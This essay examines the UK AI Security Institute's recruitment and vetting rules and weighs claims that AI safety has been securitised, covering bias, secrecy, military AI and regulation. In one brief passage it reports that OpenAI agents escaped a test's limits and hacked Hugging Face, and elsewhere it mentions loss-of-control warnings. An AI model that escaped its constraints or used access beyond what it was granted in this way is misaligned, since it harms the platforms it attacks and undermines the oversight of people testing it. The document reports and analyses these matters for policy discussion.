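| Post | Open to this researcher? | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
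| UK: leader of the agentic risk modelling team | Probably, if the terms match the team's earlier advert | Any nationality; SC eligibility preferred, which takes two years' residence |
| UK: cyber and autonomous systems, expression of interest | Yes | Any nationality; CTC eligibility preferred, which usually takes two years |
| UK: chem-bio, expression of interest | No | DV required, with five years' residence in the last ten |
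| UK: chem-bio software engineer | No | UK nationals only |
| UK: non-technical posts | Probably not | Civil service nationality rules |
| US centre: any staff post | No | US citizens only |

The researcher can therefore apply for the work that best fits their training. But according to the agentic team's earlier advert, DV might be needed, and the AI Security Institute says on its careers page that DV usually requires at least ten years' residence. That would rule the researcher out of DV for now, though they might still work on the team without seeing its most sensitive material. The promise of access to government knowledge is worth less to this researcher than it sounds, because the vetting rules bar them from chem-bio work, where secret knowledge probably matters most, but allow alignment work, where it probably matters least.

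A US citizen with the same two years in London would have more choice. They could apply for the same British technical posts, except the chem-bio ones, and, if willing to move, for American posts that do not require a current clearance. Xander Davies, the American who leads UK AISI's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

### How well recruitment has gone

UK AISI has built a sizeable team, although published counts differ. The Star reported roughly 100 employees in total in May 2026, while the institute itself listed more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, in June. Transformer reported in July that the institute had more than three times the American centre's staff and almost six times its funding.

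Special recruitment rules helped the institute compete for candidates. In 2024 it told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring, that it was competing for people used to starting work about a week after applying. The law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs but allows exceptions. Under a pilot called "Class Approvals", the Commission let the institute make a small number of appointments without a full competition, provided the roles were of agreed types and candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission later expanded the pilot and extended the approach to other organisations, according to its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The case for the exception rested on speed and a shortage of technical skills in government, not on secrecy.

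Some of these appointments are short. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the institute's head of testing as a temporary appointment approved for 24 months. In the US government, even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

The success of the recruitment is harder to judge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with drawing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries, but they link to the Commission's own account, which gives no figures for applications, refused offers or departures. Several prominent people have left. The institute's careers page quotes two researchers, Irving and Yarin Gal, praising their time there, and labels both "former". In October the institute was inviting expressions of interest from potential research directors.

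None of this evidence separates the effect of the security message from the effects of pay, mission or access to models. The institute changed its name in 2025 as AI systems were becoming much more capable, which may have attracted applicants regardless of the name. Comparing the two countries does not help much, because the American centre demands more security clearance and has fewer staff, but its far smaller budget, citizens-only rule and lack of a permanent director could also explain the smaller staff. A better test would be to run two versions of the same advert, one with the security language and one without, and to ask people who turned down offers why.

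## The case that AI safety has been securitised, and the replies

In international relations, securitisation is the process of turning an issue into a security threat and moving it away from ordinary political debate. Scholars disagree about how this happens. A job advert fits one of the two main accounts poorly and the other fairly well, so whether the institutes' recruitment counts as securitisation depends a good deal on which account one accepts.

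### Speeches and routines

The better-known account comes from *Security* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the "Copenhagen School". Someone with authority, such as a minister, declares a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state, an economy or a species. This declaration is only a "securitising move" until the relevant audience agrees. If it does, the speaker gains what the book calls "endorsement of emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*). Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of terrorism, which kills far fewer people each year than traffic accidents but which governments have used to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

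The theory applies once a threat has gained enough acceptance that governments could justify emergency measures, even if they never take them. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, criticises this test as vague, partly because a speaker may face several audiences. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, Tony Blair won Parliament's formal agreement but not public support.

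Didier Bigo, a French political scientist, looks for securitisation in routine work more than in speeches. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010), an essay he co-wrote, argues that security professionals define threats through their everyday habits, tools and know-how, often without any talk of emergency. It describes these professionals as a "field", a social space with its own rivalries and barriers to entry. The field can draw in neighbouring professions, as when police and soldiers began to take on each other's work.

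Here is how the two accounts apply to some of the cases covered so far:

| Case | Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde | Bigo |
|---|---|---|
| UK advert offering work with national security experts | Poor fit: it asks people to apply for a job, not to accept emergency powers | Partial fit: it brings researchers into contact with security professionals |
| Developed Vetting for chem-bio posts | Poor fit: it is a standing rule | Good fit: vetting is a cost of entry and limits who sees the evidence |
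| UK AISI appointments without full competition | Looks like a fit, but the law allows exceptions and the reasons were speed and scarce skills | Poor fit: the reasons had nothing to do with security |
| US government requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model | Closest fit: a forceful intervention over a model with advanced cyber capabilities | Less clear: politicians and advisers fought over the decision |

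Bigo's account is a weak test because almost any public laboratory that vets its staff and consults the police would count as securitised, including one that stores dangerous viruses. Showing that the institutes are securitised in this sense doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. To show that, critics need to point to effects, such as risks that nobody studies any more or findings that the public cannot see.

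The Copenhagen account is awkward for AI safety researchers, because some of them use the language of survival more freely than security officials do. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of AI ending the human species within ten years at more than 10%, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Asked about AI's dangers in the Commons, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, used a much milder phrase, acknowledging "risks to national security". Hubinger's warning has the form of a securitising move on behalf of humanity. National-security framing partly shifts the concern from humanity's survival to the state's.

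Securitisation also differs from militarisation, which means putting something to military use or under military control. UK AISI's work with the Home Office on images of child sexual abuse is security work, but it is not military. Computer security is also a separate concept. Rachovitsa's *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* uses "AI security" in roughly that sense, to mean protecting AI models and infrastructure from outside threats and malicious actors. UK AISI uses the word "security" more broadly. It studies problems such as a chatbot explaining how to make a nerve agent, which can happen even when the software is secure.

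Most of the criticism that follows concerns the renaming of the institutes or wider AI policy, not hiring. Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, comes closest to addressing recruitment.

### Bias and other social harms

When the UK institute changed its name in February 2025, The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics who objected to the exclusion of bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, said the decision risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing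 downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that the largest internet platforms would decide which data to train models on.

The critics have a strong case on bias. Rishi Sunak, as prime minister in 2023, said that the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Peter Kyle's defence that the work "won't change" answers the criticism only if the institute had never done much of what Sunak promised.

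The government's better defence is that other parts of the state deal with social harms. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, cited a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a social media ban for under-16s, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). A ban probably does more about harms like these than a testing institute could, but neither measure would help someone whom a biased system wrongly flags for benefit fraud.

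Rachovitsa claims more broadly that both institutes now "focus only on security risks". She notes that UK AISI replaced "societal impacts" with the vaguer "societal resilience" in its public materials, and removed references to "unequal outcomes". The change of wording matters, but "only" overstates UK AISI's focus on security, unless "security" covers nearly everything. UK AISI has published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, which is a social effect of AI, and it continues to work on alignment.

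The strongest evidence against the broader claim is a November 2026 letter in which the institute's directors warned Burnham about loss of control, not misuse. They wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also wrote that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had become a much closer prospect in recent months.

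UK AISI's agenda has narrowed, but less than its new name suggests. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that in 2023 the government defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. That definition covers misuse and loss of control, which the institute still works on, and bias, which it has dropped.

Rachovitsa's point about recruitment concerns the United States, where she reports that NIST told scientists who partner with the US centre to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expects of members. The instruction is not a hiring rule, because these scientists are not employees. It still signals which expertise the agency wants, and a fairness researcher could reasonably conclude that theirs is not wanted. By contrast, at least one UK AISI advert, for its agentic risk team,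 named research on alignment and safety as a suitable background.

### Secrecy and public scrutiny

If officials treat AI as a security matter, they may tell the public and Parliament less about it. The US centre has paused public reports on its model reviews, and UK AISI shares some research only with certain agencies and companies. MPs have also had trouble meeting UK AISI. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to its director, Henry de Zoete, to ask for a meeting to be arranged urgently, because a request it had made in July "went unconfirmed until this week".

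The institute changed both its department and its director that summer, which could explain the delay without secrecy. Even so, a committee of MPs examining AI safety waited almost two months for the state's main experts on the subject to confirm a meeting.

In the institute's defence, it publishes findings that are specific and relevant to national security. For instance, it has reported that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the government published the institute's analysis of the capabilities of models such as Mythos. The institute also put de Zoete and Burnikell's letter on its website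 the day Burnham cited it to MPs.

Some findings are dangerous to publish. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer fixed the problem, and a record of which of a model's instructions for making a pathogen are correct would be useful for much longer. The head of MI5, the UK's domestic intelligence agency, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for attack methods and biological weapons, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

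This argument justifies withholding methods, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold conclusions. An institute can say that a model gives novices meaningful help with a weapon without saying which steps it helps with. The hazard argument therefore does little to explain the American pause, which applied to public reports on model reviews, not just to dangerous details. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials have held back a result because it is dangerous, because a company objects or because it is embarrassing. Some of UK AISI's secrecy may have commercial causes, in which case it would exist without the national-security framing.

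### Military AI and the institutes' approval

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's social consequences, objected to a different part of the 2025 announcement, UK AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. She took it as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate the risks, but warned that superficial testing could give these systems "a clean chit before they are ready".

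Khlaaf's concern is partly for national security itself. She argued that attackers can exploit weaknesses in frontier models and that adversaries may be able to extract sensitive training data. She wanted evaluation insulated from industry partnerships, which UK AISI cannot easily offer while it depends on companies for pre-release access.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make this argument by comparing AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, a former Manhattan Project engineer, proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. Engineers can test a design against such a limit, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have instead set their own standards, keeping terms such as "red-teaming" (attacking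 a system to find its faults) while weakening their meaning. They call this "safety revisionism", and argue that talk of an arms race with China then makes the weaker standards acceptable for military systems.

This criticism concerns military AI and the people who set its standards, not the institutes' hiring. It applies to the institutes only if their test results serve as a kind of approval. Kyle described the work with the defence laboratory as collaboration on models' dual-use abilities, which means finding out what models can do. The US centre's published tasks do not include approving military systems. According to Khlaaf and West, Starr thought technologists in a democracy should measure risks and leave society to decide which ones to accept. UK AISI tests models and advises ministers, which looks close to that ideal.

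A company could still cite a favourable test when selling a model to a defence ministry. Khlaaf warned of this at the time of the renaming, but she gave no example of it happening in her statement. The point about missing limits is harder to answer. In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds first in their list of ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. Without a threshold, testers can report that one model is better at hacking than the last, but they have no agreed basis for calling either safe enough to use.

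### Rivalry and regulation

When one state builds up its defences, others can't be sure its intentions are peaceful, so they build up theirs as well, which can leave everyone less secure. Critical Legal Thinking describes this "security dilemma" as one of the Copenhagen School's reasons for being wary of security language.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, applies a similar worry to AI. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must remove safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that it depends on three assumptions, all of them false:

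- **A lead in AI lasts.** The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.
- **Rules slow innovation down.** Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment.
- **Winning the race makes a country safer.** Deregulation leaves everyone more exposed, first to cyberattacks and disinformation, later to biological weapons and eventually to AI systems that nobody can control.

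UK AISI's own figures support Abiri on the first point, since the two open-weight models it found to be four to seven months behind are both Chinese.

Abiri criticises American and Chinese policy and AI companies' lobbying, not the institutes' recruitment. He accepts that AI poses national security challenges and thinks they call for stronger regulation. He objects to the idea of a race, which is only one form of national-security framing. The American centre, whose tasks include assessing adversaries' systems and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation, fits his description fairly well. The British institute does not fit it. Burnham used the institute's warning about loss of control to argue for a G20 agreement on AI, with principles including control, transparency and independent verification.

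Joint testing is the most obvious evidence of cooperation. Britain and the United States both belong to an international network of AI safety institutes, created in 2024 to share resources and evaluate models together. But Rachovitsa reports that the Americans stayed out of the network's second and third joint exercises, while Britain helped to lead both. The two countries also unsuccessfully proposed renaming the network. The head of South Korea's institute responded to the new British and American policies by saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The White House's request in September 2026 that companies withhold new models from British testers suggests that rivalry can affect close allies too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see an opening for Britain, because UK AISI belongs to neither AI superpower and so could act as an "honest broker" on technical questions.

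Defenders of the security label could also argue that it kept the institutes funded and kept governments listening to them. Some critics of the Copenhagen School similarly think governments should treat climate change as a security threat so that they mobilise enough resources. The British institute's history gives the defenders some support. Sunak told The Star that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind raised national security, along with jobs and government, at the 2023 meeting that led to the institute's creation.

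The securitisation argument is weaker on funding. The American centre's job adverts are more explicit about security than the British ones, yet UK AISI is far better funded. Security framing evidently doesn't guarantee a large budget, though politics may explain much of the difference.

### Too little power

A different complaint, that UK AISI has too little legal power, became prominent in Britain in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). According to AJ Bell, the Financial Times reported that month that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

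UK AISI could not have compelled Anthropic to hand the model over, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would require legislation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The gaps it listed include no statutory access to models, no mandatory reporting of incidents and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

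This complaint fits badly with the idea that Britain has securitised AI in the Copenhagen sense. Critics of securitisation fear that a government will use a threat to escape the normal rules. British ministers have described threats. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, told business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that once required rare expertise, and Burnham said in November that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. Yet the state's testers still need a company's permission to examine its model before release. If Parliament debated and passed a law giving them a right of access, that would be ordinary politics. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", which lets ministers decide when a law is needed.
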